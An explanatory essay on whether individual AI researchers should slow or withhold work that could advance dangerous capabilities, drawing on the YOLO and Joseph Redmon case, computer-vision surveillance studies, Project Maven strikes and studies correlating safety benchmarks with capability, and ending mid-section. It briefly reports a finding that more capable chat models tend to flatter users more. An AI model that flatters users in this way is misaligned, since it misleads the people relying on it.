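# Should individual AI researchers slow down work that might advance dangerous capabilities?

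## What decision does the researcher face?

Methods in artificial intelligence (AI) research often turn out to be useful for tasks their inventors did not have in mind. A way of teaching a program to find tumours in scans may also work on satellite photographs, and a trick that makes one program learn faster may do the same for many others. Researchers usually welcome this. But some of them believe that AI systems could do great harm as they grow more powerful. If they do ordinary AI research for a living, there is some chance, probably a small one, that their next project will help to cause that harm. They have to decide whether to slow the work down, keep part of it back, or drop it.

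In this debate, capabilities are what AI systems can do, from labelling photographs to writing software, and capabilities research aims to make them able to do more. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Both terms classify projects by their aim, which may differ from their effects. A capability spillover (or "capabilities externality") is an advance in general capabilities that comes as a by-product of work with some other aim. A result is dual use if it serves both a beneficial purpose and a harmful one, whatever its inventor intended.

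Describing a project as "safety" work in a grant application does not show that it will reduce risk. Alignment work, for example, tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, but it could also raise large-scale risks. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes four problems that could cause this, and urges governments and other public-interest bodies that support alignment work to back "specifically alignment work that reduces accident or misuse risks".

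### An invented example

A hypothetical university researcher works on pedestrian detectors, programs that mark where people are in images from a car's camera. Detectors trained on clear-weather images miss people in fog, and she wants to make them reliable there. The project sounds harmless, and she hopes it will lead to cars hitting fewer pedestrians.

The problem is a real one and so are the methods she would draw on. Fog dims the light that comes from an object and adds a grey glow of its own, and both effects grow with distance. The Koschmieder model, a standard formula for visibility, puts it like this:

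I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the colour of a point on a clear day, A is the colour of the fog, I is the colour the camera records, and t is the share of the light that survives a distance d through fog of density β. Anyone who knows the distances in a clear photograph can therefore compute a foggy version of it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how researchers did this to a well-known collection of street scenes. It also describes how others then trained detectors to form matching internal representations of clear and foggy pictures, so that nobody had to label the foggy ones by hand. Artificial fog matters because real foggy test pictures are scarce (one standard set has 101). Another approach combines several sensors. In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), fixed sensor weights brought no significant improvement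 once fog had degraded the individual detectors, but weights that changed with the conditions outperformed both fixed weights and each detector alone.

Suppose the fog researcher's own method works because a new training procedure makes a network learn features that remain usable when its input is corrupt or incomplete. The procedure could have two further uses.

The first is drones. Their cameras also have to find small figures through haze, and detection fails in similar ways. *HazyDet* (2024), a benchmark for detecting objects from drones in hazy scenes, shows that detectors miss targets that are small from above and blurred by haze. The remedies are similar too. Reviewing earlier work, *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports that training on bad-weather images has generally helped more than cleaning up images before detection. An engineer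 could easily think of applying the fog researcher's method to drones, which could then be used to find soldiers or protesters in fog as well as lost hikers.

The other use is less obvious. Her procedure is not specific to fog or pedestrians, so if it lets a network learn more from the same data, the people who train general models, such as the language models behind chatbots, might adopt it. Their models would then become somewhat better at many things at once. This is speculation about an invented case, and a technique from a narrow area of computer vision will probably not spread that far. Her decision is difficult only because she cannot rule it out.

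### Two kinds of harm

People tend to discuss the drone and the general model together, as if they were one worry. They call for different reasoning.

In the drone case, the harm is misuse of a specific tool. Someone uses the researcher's detector for a purpose she abhors, and there is a victim. She can ask fairly concrete questions, such as who wants a detector that works in fog, whether they already have one, how much better hers is, and whether it is ready to run or would take them a year of engineering.

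With the general model, the harm is a contribution to progress across the field, which brings dangerous AI closer even if nobody involved has a bad purpose. Powerful systems arrive somewhat earlier, so people have less time to learn how to make them safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) sets out the basic reasoning. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in the paper for himself, distinguishes our ability to build new levels of capability safely ("safety progress") from our ability to hold capabilities back when safety requires it ("capability restraint"). Safety progress takes time, and if there is too little of it at each stage to make the next stage safe, the result could be the destruction of humanity. On this view, an advance in general capabilities reduces the time available for safety progress. The amount of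 time lost to one project is its counterfactual speed-up, meaning how much earlier an advance arrives than it would have without that project. Below, a "breakthrough" is a result that noticeably brings forward the date of more powerful systems.

Unlike the misuse argument, this argument assumes that it is worse for advanced AI to arrive sooner. Someone who sees no realistic path from AI to catastrophe and expects it to cure diseases will count the same speed-up as a benefit. Even Carlsmith, who thinks the danger is realistic, counts the delay of AI's benefits as a downside of restraint. The fog researcher can object to the armed drone without judging how dangerous advanced AI is, but she has to make that judgment before she can say whether her contribution to general progress counts against doing the work.

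The two harms differ in how her work leads to the damage, which determines what she could do about it. An impatient military buyer would want a trained detector that is ready to install, so keeping it off the internet might do some good against misuse. It would do very little about general progress if she published the training procedure, because the idea is the valuable part for that purpose. This division is different from the more common one between accident and misuse, which concerns what finally goes wrong. General progress can lead to either, since a more powerful model may do damage that nobody intended, or a criminal may use it.

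Companies behave as if ideas had this power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the aim as removing confidential "information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company protecting ordinary commercial secrets would make the same redactions, so they are little evidence of danger. They do suggest that a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models of its time, thinks a rival could move faster just by reading a description of its work.

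### What she can choose

The fog researcher can carry on as planned. She can change topic, for example by measuring how badly the detectors already on the road perform, which may help pedestrians without giving anyone a better detector. She can narrow the work by tuning a detector to the height of a car's camera and one set of sensors instead of developing the general training procedure, and accept that the detector will be useless for much else. She can delay, either by starting later or by finishing the work and waiting a year to publish. She can withhold results, publishing the detection scores but not the procedure, or the procedure but not the trained detector. She can stop. She can also hold back in any of these ways only if the three or four other groups working on the same problem do so too.

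Pacing is the usual term for slowing, narrowing, postponing or withholding one's work because of what it might enable. Withdrawal means leaving a job, a field or a line of research for the same reason. The distinction matters because much of the argument about whether researchers should "stop" concerns people who could have paced their work instead.

All of these options have drawbacks, and not only for her career. If the detector would have worked, a year's delay means a year in which cars hit people it would have detected. Some of the options also depend on facts she may not have. Delay reduces the general harm only if somebody uses the time, say to develop safeguards that would otherwise have come too late. Changing topics helps only if the new topic is less risky. To act if others act, she has to find out what they are doing, which is not easy when research is unpublished.

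Carrying on differs from the rest in one respect. It is the default, so a researcher can choose it without having weighed anything.

### Where the question comes from

That last point troubled the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who raised it on an online AI safety forum in August 2019. Krueger's *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* (2019) is a proposal of about two pages for a study that Krueger believed nobody had done. It reports "some amount of consensus" that people who work on AI safety, at least those who use mainstream machine-learning methods, need not worry much about how their projects affect capabilities. On this view, newcomers might even advance capabilities on purpose to build a career. Krueger thought the best argument for this attitude was that somebody else would probably do the same work anyway, likely within six months.

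Krueger mostly agreed, partly from experience. He had avoided ambitious projects that might have made his name because he was concerned about advancing capabilities, and each time he soon saw someone else do what he had been considering. But he worried that the consensus might have come from motivated reasoning and groupthink. Researchers want to continue their research and, he suspected, would probably do so even if there were a compelling case against it, and each of them sees that nobody else is worrying. He suggested that, if a first look showed the question to be tractable, one to four people should spend up to two years studying it thoroughly and write practical guidelines. These would cover when a researcher should be concerned about advancing capabilities, how to judge the size of the concern, and whether it should rule out a project or only change how its results are published.

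This is weak evidence of what researchers thought in 2019, because it is one insider's impression rather than a survey. Even if the suspicion about motives is right, the belief could still be correct, since people can hold correct beliefs for bad reasons, and Krueger himself held this one. Still, the six-month estimate deserves a closer look than the consensus apparently gave it. If someone else would do the work within six months, doing it now brings the result forward by up to six months, which may or may not be negligible.

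The estimate also applies only where many people are pursuing the same line of research. Krueger made an exception for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that by then kept some of its research secret. He thought it had a reasonable case for secrecy because it worked outside the mainstream paradigms. The fog researcher's detector is replaceable because many groups work on detection in fog, but her training procedure may not be if it is as unusual as the example supposes.

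Individuals are still arguing the point seven years later. In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, Cameron D. (2026) criticizes an argument similar to the six-month one. It holds that safety-minded outsiders can speak freely because capabilities researchers have thought harder about these matters and will already know anything an outsider could tell them. Cameron D. used to reason this way but now rejects it, partly because some questions have so many interlocking parts and plausible lines of attack. This is a fair objection, since researchers who have thought more about a question have not necessarily thought of everything. Cameron D. does not know what should change in practice, and thinks it may be nothing.

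AI development around the individual researcher has sped up since 2019. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI systems there can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still judge which ideas to pursue. One person's choice of idea can therefore lead to a result much sooner than it used to.

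Much of the current discussion uses "pace" in a wider sense. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, refers to the pace of the whole industry, whereas the fog researcher can pace only her own work. Both senses matter to some of the people who signed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder.

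A rule for the industry would not necessarily relieve her of the decision either. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose to limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, and they treat activities that need little computation as negligible. A university project on fog would very likely go unnoticed. Yet ideas developed outside such a limit can weaken it. Carlsmith points out that algorithmic research is harder to monitor or prevent than access to computing power, and that as algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes restraint yields more capability, at least for those who have the latest algorithms.

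## What has computer vision research been used for beyond its stated purpose?

Computer vision is the part of AI that gets information from images and video. The fog researcher fears that someone will put her detector on a drone and use it against people. Others in her field have argued about such fears for years, and there are real cases to discuss. The best known is that of Joseph Redmon, who helped invent a very fast object detector as a graduate student at the University of Washington and later quit vision research because of what people were doing with it.

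### Redmon and YOLO

An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises in a picture and labels it. Earlier detectors adapted programs designed to classify pictures. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) trained a single neural network to produce all the boxes and labels in one pass over the whole picture. Their system, YOLO, processed 45 frames a second, fast enough for live video. It placed boxes less accurately than the best systems of the time, but it was less likely to report objects in empty background and did better than its rivals when switched from photographs to artwork.

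The third version, which Redmon and Farhadi (2018) described in *YOLOv3*, lays a grid over the picture and proposes three boxes for each cell. For every box the network computes four numbers. Two of them fix the centre, one across the picture and one down it, and the other two fix the width and the height. If t stands for whichever number is in use, the formulas are:

centre = c + σ(t)

size = p · e^t

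Here c is the position of the cell and p is the width or height of a preset box. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which keeps the centre of the box inside its cell. Each box also gets a score for whether it contains an object, and 80 more for the kinds of object labelled in a standard photo collection, including "person". The network does this on a coarse, a medium and a fine grid, which helps it find small objects. It produces 6,300 candidate boxes from a 320-by-320-pixel picture in 22 milliseconds, and a last step removes the weak and duplicate ones.

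Redmon's paper is flippant throughout, and he ends it by asking what people will do with these detectors now that they have them. He observed that many vision researchers worked at Google and Facebook, and pretended to find this reassuring. He named the military as the other big funder, and disclosed in a footnote that his own money came from Google and the US Office of Naval Research. He hoped that most users were counting zebras or tracking their cats, but thought that researchers had a responsibility "to at least consider the harm our work might be doing". According to *Code No Evil*, an article in an AI newsletter, he gave a TEDx talk the same year in which he described his horror on learning that the US Army used his algorithms to help battlefield drones track targets.

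Redmon announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had just asked authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto asked for an example of a paper that someone should withhold for that reason, and Redmon offered himself as an example. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reproduces his tweet, which gives "the impact my work was having" as his reason and mentions military applications and privacy. *Code No Evil* misquotes him as seeing "almost no upside and enormous downside risk" in computer vision. Torkington (2020), in *Four short links*, includes the preceding sentence, which shows that Redmon was talking about facial recognition.

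Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) collected the replies. Grosse thought predicting the effects of AI takes expertise, so specialists should do it instead of the researchers who write the papers. Redmon called this a really bad argument, and in his own case he did not have to predict a military use because he had already heard about one. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, thought Redmon could have used his standing to raise awareness. Others suggested that he keep to medical imaging. That would have changed the application, but a better general detector is just as reusable if its inventor tests it on scans.

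Other developers continued YOLO without him. Two months after his announcement they released a fourth version, which ran twice as fast as a leading competitor at comparable accuracy, as Synced reported in *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020). Another version followed by June, and the newsletter Import AI (2020) singled out who had made it as the interesting thing about it. Two months is very little time to build such a system, so his successors had probably started before his announcement. It is harder to say whether he delayed anything. Two years separate the third version from the fourth, and perhaps he would have released a better version in that time, but other groups were improving their own detectors meanwhile.

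Redmon had put the YOLO code online, and by the time he objected to its uses he could no longer take it back. According to the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), the third version was still the most popular of the series six years after its release. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) notes that YOLO detectors are now used in self-driving cars, robots and video surveillance.

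### How much of the field is surveillance?

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tried to measure how much computer vision research as a whole contributes to surveillance. They collected more than 19,000 papers published at the field's main conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

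In the first of two analyses, six people closely read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents and sorted each document by the most specific kind of human data its technology dealt with.

| Most specific kind of data | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as streets and offices | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of a person's life or preferences | 1% | 5% |
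| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents. Bodies and body parts alone account for 68% of all 200 documents.

The second analysis used a computer to search the full collection, counting a patent as a surveillance patent if its text contained at least one word from a list. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents grew more than fivefold, partly because patents cited far more papers overall in the 2010s.

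The keyword list is too broad. It includes "surveillance", "military" and "prison", but also "pedestrian", "street", "hand", "office" and "recommend". A patent on automatic braking would count if it used the word "pedestrian". A plain search for "hand" also finds "on the other hand", and a search for "office" finds the many US patents that mention the Patent and Trademark Office. Kalluri and colleagues checked ten patents for each word and dropped ambiguous words such as "store", but ten is a small sample. They also describe a cited paper as "used in" the patent, although inventors cite earlier work for many reasons, including to explain how their invention differs from it. The rise to 79% is therefore poor evidence of how much surveillance technology people built.

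The hand-coded figures are more solid, but they depend on a very broad definition. The study defines surveillance, at its most general, as any gathering of, or attending to, data that someone could connect to other people. By that definition, a car that detects a pedestrian in time to stop is conducting surveillance. The study's authors acknowledge and defend this breadth. One of them, Luca Soldaini, told 404 Media, for its article *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, that self-driving cars record passers-by without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. That is a good reason to worry about what car companies store, but a weaker one to count the detector itself as surveillance, because a car could detect a pedestrian, brake, and delete the picture.

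Kalluri and colleagues are more persuasive about the language of vision papers, which often call people "objects". One paper they read is about classifying objects and never mentions humans in its text, but tiny print in its first figure lists "person", "people" and "person sitting" among the classes. A search for papers explicitly about people would miss it.

A narrow definition gives a very different result. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) looked at roughly 260,000 vision papers from 2015 to 2019 and counted only those that addressed one of six tasks, such as recognising faces, counting crowds, or recognising the same person on another camera. They found about 14,000, or 5.5%. They left out tasks with many other uses, such as cleaning up noisy images, and call their estimate conservative. General-purpose tasks,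 such as object detection, appeared in roughly half of the papers from 2019.

The two studies hardly contradict each other. Few vision researchers work on surveillance itself, but a great many work on methods that help with it. The fog researcher's pedestrian detector counts toward the 90% but not the 5.5%. Neither number measures how often anyone has turned work like hers into surveillance products, or how much harder those products would have been to build without it.

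### Search and rescue

Robotics researchers often say that their machines will find disaster victims. In *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, Jackson and Scott (2026) found the phrase "search and rescue" in 155 papers from one large robotics conference over 20 years, and in roughly 192 from a human-robot interaction conference. Jackson and Scott, who teach computer science at Colorado College, suspect that researchers often use the phrase to deflect moral criticism. They coined "sidepromising" to describe developing a harmful technology while emphasizing its hypothetical benefits and playing down its harms.

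They ask whether rescue is plausibly among the most likely uses of the work, without trying to guess what its authors intended. For some robots it is, such as one with a conveyor belt that carries an injured person into its body. They call work "dual-use" when people are more likely to use it for something else, such as surveillance or killing, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning. Much of this work can help find people but not rescue them, and drones are the standard example. They call a use "implausible" when the work would hardly help rescuers at all, as with a robot that can roll up stairs but has no evident advantage over a dog, a human expert or a drone.

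Jackson and Scott's most disturbing example is a set of drone photographs for training software to find people who need rescue. Besides the injured and exhausted, it shows people running and people who seem to be hiding under cars. Jackson and Scott grant that a rescuer might need to spot such people, but point out that someone may also run or hide because he is afraid of the drone. Rescuers do look for people who hide, such as lost children, so the photographs don't prove what their makers intended. Whatever the intention, a detector trained on them will also find people who are running or hiding from the drone.

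The paper is a work in progress, and it gives examples of each category but doesn't count the papers in it. It also notes that, by a drone manufacturer's count, drones have helped to rescue about as many people in total as drone strikes killed in Pakistan in 2010 alone. Human operators flew those strikes, years before YOLO, so the comparison is about drones and is little evidence about the research that makes them better at finding people. The first reported rescue aided by automatic person detection from a drone took place in Poland in 2021, so the promised benefit is real, though it came late and has been small so far.

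### What carries over from a safety system

A system that brakes for pedestrians works in stages, and some of them are much more reusable than others.

The first stage turns pixels into features, such as edges, textures and the outlines of limbs, and is the easiest part to reuse. Redmon and Farhadi trained theirs to classify ordinary photographs and then used it for detection, which is routine practice. Next, the detector turns features into boxes and labels. The formulas given above are not specific to roads or people, but the training pictures and the nine preset box sizes that Redmon and Farhadi derived from them do depend on the setting. Detecting objects from the air requires new labelled pictures and probably new box sizes, which takes work but is ordinary engineering. Eight months after Redmon and Farhadi published YOLOv3, *Car Detection using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) compared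 it with an older detector for finding cars from drones.

Sometimes the same improvement helps both the stated purpose and other uses. On a standard measure of accuracy for small objects, the second version of YOLO scored 5.0 out of 100 and the third scored 18.3. Better detection of small objects can help a car detect a child far down the road, and it can also help a drone detect people on the ground.

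Driver assistance software then links the boxes from one frame to the next to determine which way a pedestrian is walking. This tracking step can also be used elsewhere, because following a person through a video is much the same task whatever the purpose. The last stages estimate whether the car and the person will collide and, if so, apply the brakes. These stages are of little use elsewhere because they depend on the camera's height and the vehicle's behaviour.

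A pedestrian detector also lacks much of what targeting requires. It doesn't distinguish between people, because a car must stop for anyone. A user who wants to pick out a particular person, or tell a soldier from a farmer, needs other software and information, and someone has to decide what to do with the result. These limits don't protect people from a user who is willing to attack indiscriminately.

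Disaster response has more in common with the harmful uses than driving does. A rescue drone already searches from above for people who are small and partly hidden, so a hostile user could reuse the training images along with everything else. Judged by how much of the work could be reused unchanged, the rescue detector is riskier than the driving detector, although its purpose is just as good.

Researchers may not be able to build a safeguard that blocks only the bad uses. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) had vision-language models, which work with both pictures and text, control a robot in tasks that involve forceful contact with a human body. They found that safeguards reduced helpful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour. These were two case studies about touching people, so the result may not apply to finding them. But a detector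 has even less information for telling good uses from bad, because it outputs the same box for a lost hiker as for a fugitive.

Vision-language models may also make specialised detectors matter less. Security companies have begun to build them into video surveillance systems, so that users can describe in words what to look for instead of collecting thousands of labelled pictures. The models are not yet reliable. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, cites a test by the industry analysts IPVM in which one product returned some very impressive results and some very bad ones. As such models improve, a hostile user will need the fog researcher's detector less, at least if he can run a large model.

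### Project Maven

The US military's Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery, according to the Reuters report *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*. It has since expanded far beyond that purpose.

One early use comes close to what Redmon feared. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's software picked out a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

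Advocates of such systems say that they make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Shabibi, working with the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence of this in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before that date, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after it.

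Most of that increase comes from the number of strikes, which more than doubled, while the minimum number of deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes had previously required near certainty. Looser rules could explain the whole change. Maven may also have contributed by finding more targets, in which case deaths could rise even if each strike were more accurate. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role. The figures count against the claim that Maven made the war in Somalia safer for civilians, but they do not show that it made the war more dangerous.

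By 2026, the name Maven mostly refers to the Maven Smart System, a platform by the software company Palantir. A Pentagon memo of 9 March made it a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding (DefenseScoop, 2026). Every regional US command already uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). According to Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the platform combines drone and satellite data with radar and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" is a broad term, so the figure does not show how many of the targets a vision model found.

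The worst known incident of that war, and the most disputed, was a US strike on 28 February that hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Mathrubhumi's *US Airstrike on Iran School Caused by Outdated Intel & AI Errors* (2026) relays a report that blamed outdated intelligence and errors in the fast, AI-assisted targeting system. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, as Newsweek noted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

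If outdated intelligence was the main cause, progress in computer vision had little to do with the deaths in Minab. A detector can find a building in an image, but it can't tell whether the military's file on that building is years old. Barisha is more troubling for people who build detectors. According to Shabibi, people had looked at the scene and missed the vehicle, and the commander attacked it because the software detected it.

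## Can a researcher tell safety work from capabilities work in advance?

The fog researcher calls her project safety work because she hopes it will reduce road deaths. The history of YOLO shows that an inventor's hopes have little influence on how others use a detector. Some researchers have therefore proposed tests based on a project's likely effects. Nearly all of these tests concern general progress in AI, so they will not help her much with the worry about drones.

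### Improving the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer the best-developed set of questions. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) They observe that a more intelligent system makes fewer blunders but can do more damage, so a researcher who raises a safety score and general capabilities together can't assume that the total risk has fallen. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to improve the balance between the two by raising safety more than ordinary progress would have.

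Hendrycks and Mazeika advise measuring both progress on the safety goal and something that tracks general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two teams that start from the same model could report identical safety gains, even if one left general capabilities unchanged and the other made the model better at everything. Only the first team has clearly improved the balance between safety and capabilities.

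Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means recognizing when an input is unlike anything in a model's training data. A pedestrian detector with this ability could warn the driver in a kind of weather that its training data didn't include. They found that more accurate image classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies, but also that a method can improve anomaly detection without substantially improving accuracy. So even if a safety property generally improves with capability, researchers may still be able to improve that property alone.

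Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a questionnaire of 15 questions, six of which concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Two require written answers explaining how the work improves safety more than capabilities and how it might nevertheless hasten capabilities or catastrophe. The other four are checkboxes, and each tick counts against the project. The researcher ticks a box if the project advances a task that capabilities researchers usually work on, if it helps with general goals such as classification, efficiency or planning, if people's skill at the task correlates with their general cognitive ability, or if the safety gain comes from advancing other capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive.

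One completed example covers adversarial training, in which a network learns from images subtly altered to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on unaltered images and makes training considerably more expensive, so it does well on the balance between safety and capabilities. Most real image classifiers don't use it for the same reasons, and Hendrycks and Mazeika tick a separate box for work that competitive pressure might push aside.

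Another example is a method for anomaly detection that Hendrycks and Mazeika helped invent. They acknowledge that such work might one day help models choose which data to learn from, which could speed up general progress. They leave the "general goals" box empty, partly because there has been little crossover so far. That is reasonable, but an inventor could honestly have given the same answer about a technique that was about to spread beyond safety work.

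### Correlating safety with capability

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger team that distrusted verbal arguments of this kind. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give plausible arguments for and against the usefulness of several areas of safety research, then measure how closely scores on each area's benchmarks, or standard tests, follow general capabilities. They use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress.

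They give many models the same capability benchmarks and rescale each benchmark's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, and use it as a capabilities score. Finally, they rank the models by this score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

Here is a miniature version with invented numbers:

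| Model | Capability test 1 | Capability test 2 | Capabilities score | Safety test X | Safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.87 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −1.08 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0.29 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 0.50 | 65 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 90 | 2.15 | 70 | 50 |

With only two capability tests that rise together, the capabilities score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2. The agreement between rankings is Spearman's correlation:

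ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The ranking on test X matches the capabilities ranking except that A and B are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A developer could score higher on test X just by building a more capable model. For test Y, Σd² is 26 and ρ is −0.3, so Y doesn't measure general capability.

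Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks for language models, and a single component captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. For vision, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score. They counted a correlation below 40% as low, and noted for comparison that the math sections of two American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5%. They oriented all scores so that higher means safer.

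| Vision measure | What a good score means | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | The model recognises natural photographs that models find hard | 97.9% |
| PGD attack | The model withstands small, deliberate changes to the pixels | −41.8% |
| Brier score | The model's stated probabilities are close to what happens | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | The model is right as often as its confidence implies | 15.2% |

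The first two rows both come from work on robustness, and anyone who argued in words that robustness is distinct from capability would have argued it for both. The last two both come from work on calibration, which is about whether a model's confidence is justified. Here the mathematics explains the gap. The Brier score is the sum of two terms, and only the first is calibration:

Brier = E[(a − c)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

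In this formula, c is the model's confidence and a is how often it is right at that confidence. A detector with 90% confidence that is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one with 60% confidence that is right 60% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better), and the difference comes entirely from accuracy.

Ren and colleagues left out areas without well-established benchmarks, so the table does not cover anomaly detection. The earlier plot of image classifiers is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

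Results on language benchmarks were just as mixed. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates chatbots on giving answers that people tend to prefer, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. This is one reason people disagree about whether RLHF (training a model towards answers that people rate highly) is safety work. Resistance to flattering the user had a −66.8% correlation with capability, so more capable chat models tended to flatter users more. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure general capabilities, and that intuition is a poor guide to which ones do.

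### What the correlations leave open

The fog researcher wants to know what her method would do to capabilities, which she can't learn from a correlation across finished models. The 98.5% correlation for the Brier score means that more accurate models tend to have better Brier scores. But a researcher can improve a model's Brier score without making it more accurate, by recalibrating its confidence and leaving its answers unchanged. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may be a fair measure for comparing calibration methods on one model. They object to using it across models, and they doubt that researchers will keep holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular.

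A low correlation is no guarantee either, because it is based on existing methods, and a new method could raise both scores. The correlation also depends on which models are included. All 63 models behind the PGD figure had been through adversarial training, which tends to increase robustness but reduce accuracy, and this may partly explain the negative correlation.

A high correlation between a safety property and capabilities is a better reason to think a project unnecessary than to think it dangerous. If the property improves whenever models become more capable, it will probably improve without the researcher's help, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models improve. This advice helps researchers choose projects, but it doesn't settle whether they should hold work back.

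Later studies have partly replicated the result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, although the correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade the answers also correlated with each other largely regardless of what they were supposed to measure, so some of the agreement between two benchmarks may come from how they are scored.

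*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. One of its benchmarks asks a model to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. On the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a 0.85 correlation with general knowledge. On twenty models, the correlation was 0.16. Scoring the same twenty by their average success on harmless and unsafe records gave a correlation of 0.71. Someone who had stopped at nine models, or used the other metric, would have reached the opposite conclusion. The samples in *Safetywashing* are larger, but not large enough to remove this worry.

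Safety also doesn't appear to be a single quantity that can be balanced against capabilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks, run on 134 models, measured three separate abilities. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation. Models that were strict about refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. A researcher can still say that her method improves calibration more than accuracy, but "safety" in general is too vague for such a comparison.

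### The bottleneck test

A researcher could instead ask whether a project removes an obstacle to developing dangerous AI. The idea comes from 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. The career-advice organisation asked 22 well-informed people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and 11 replied.

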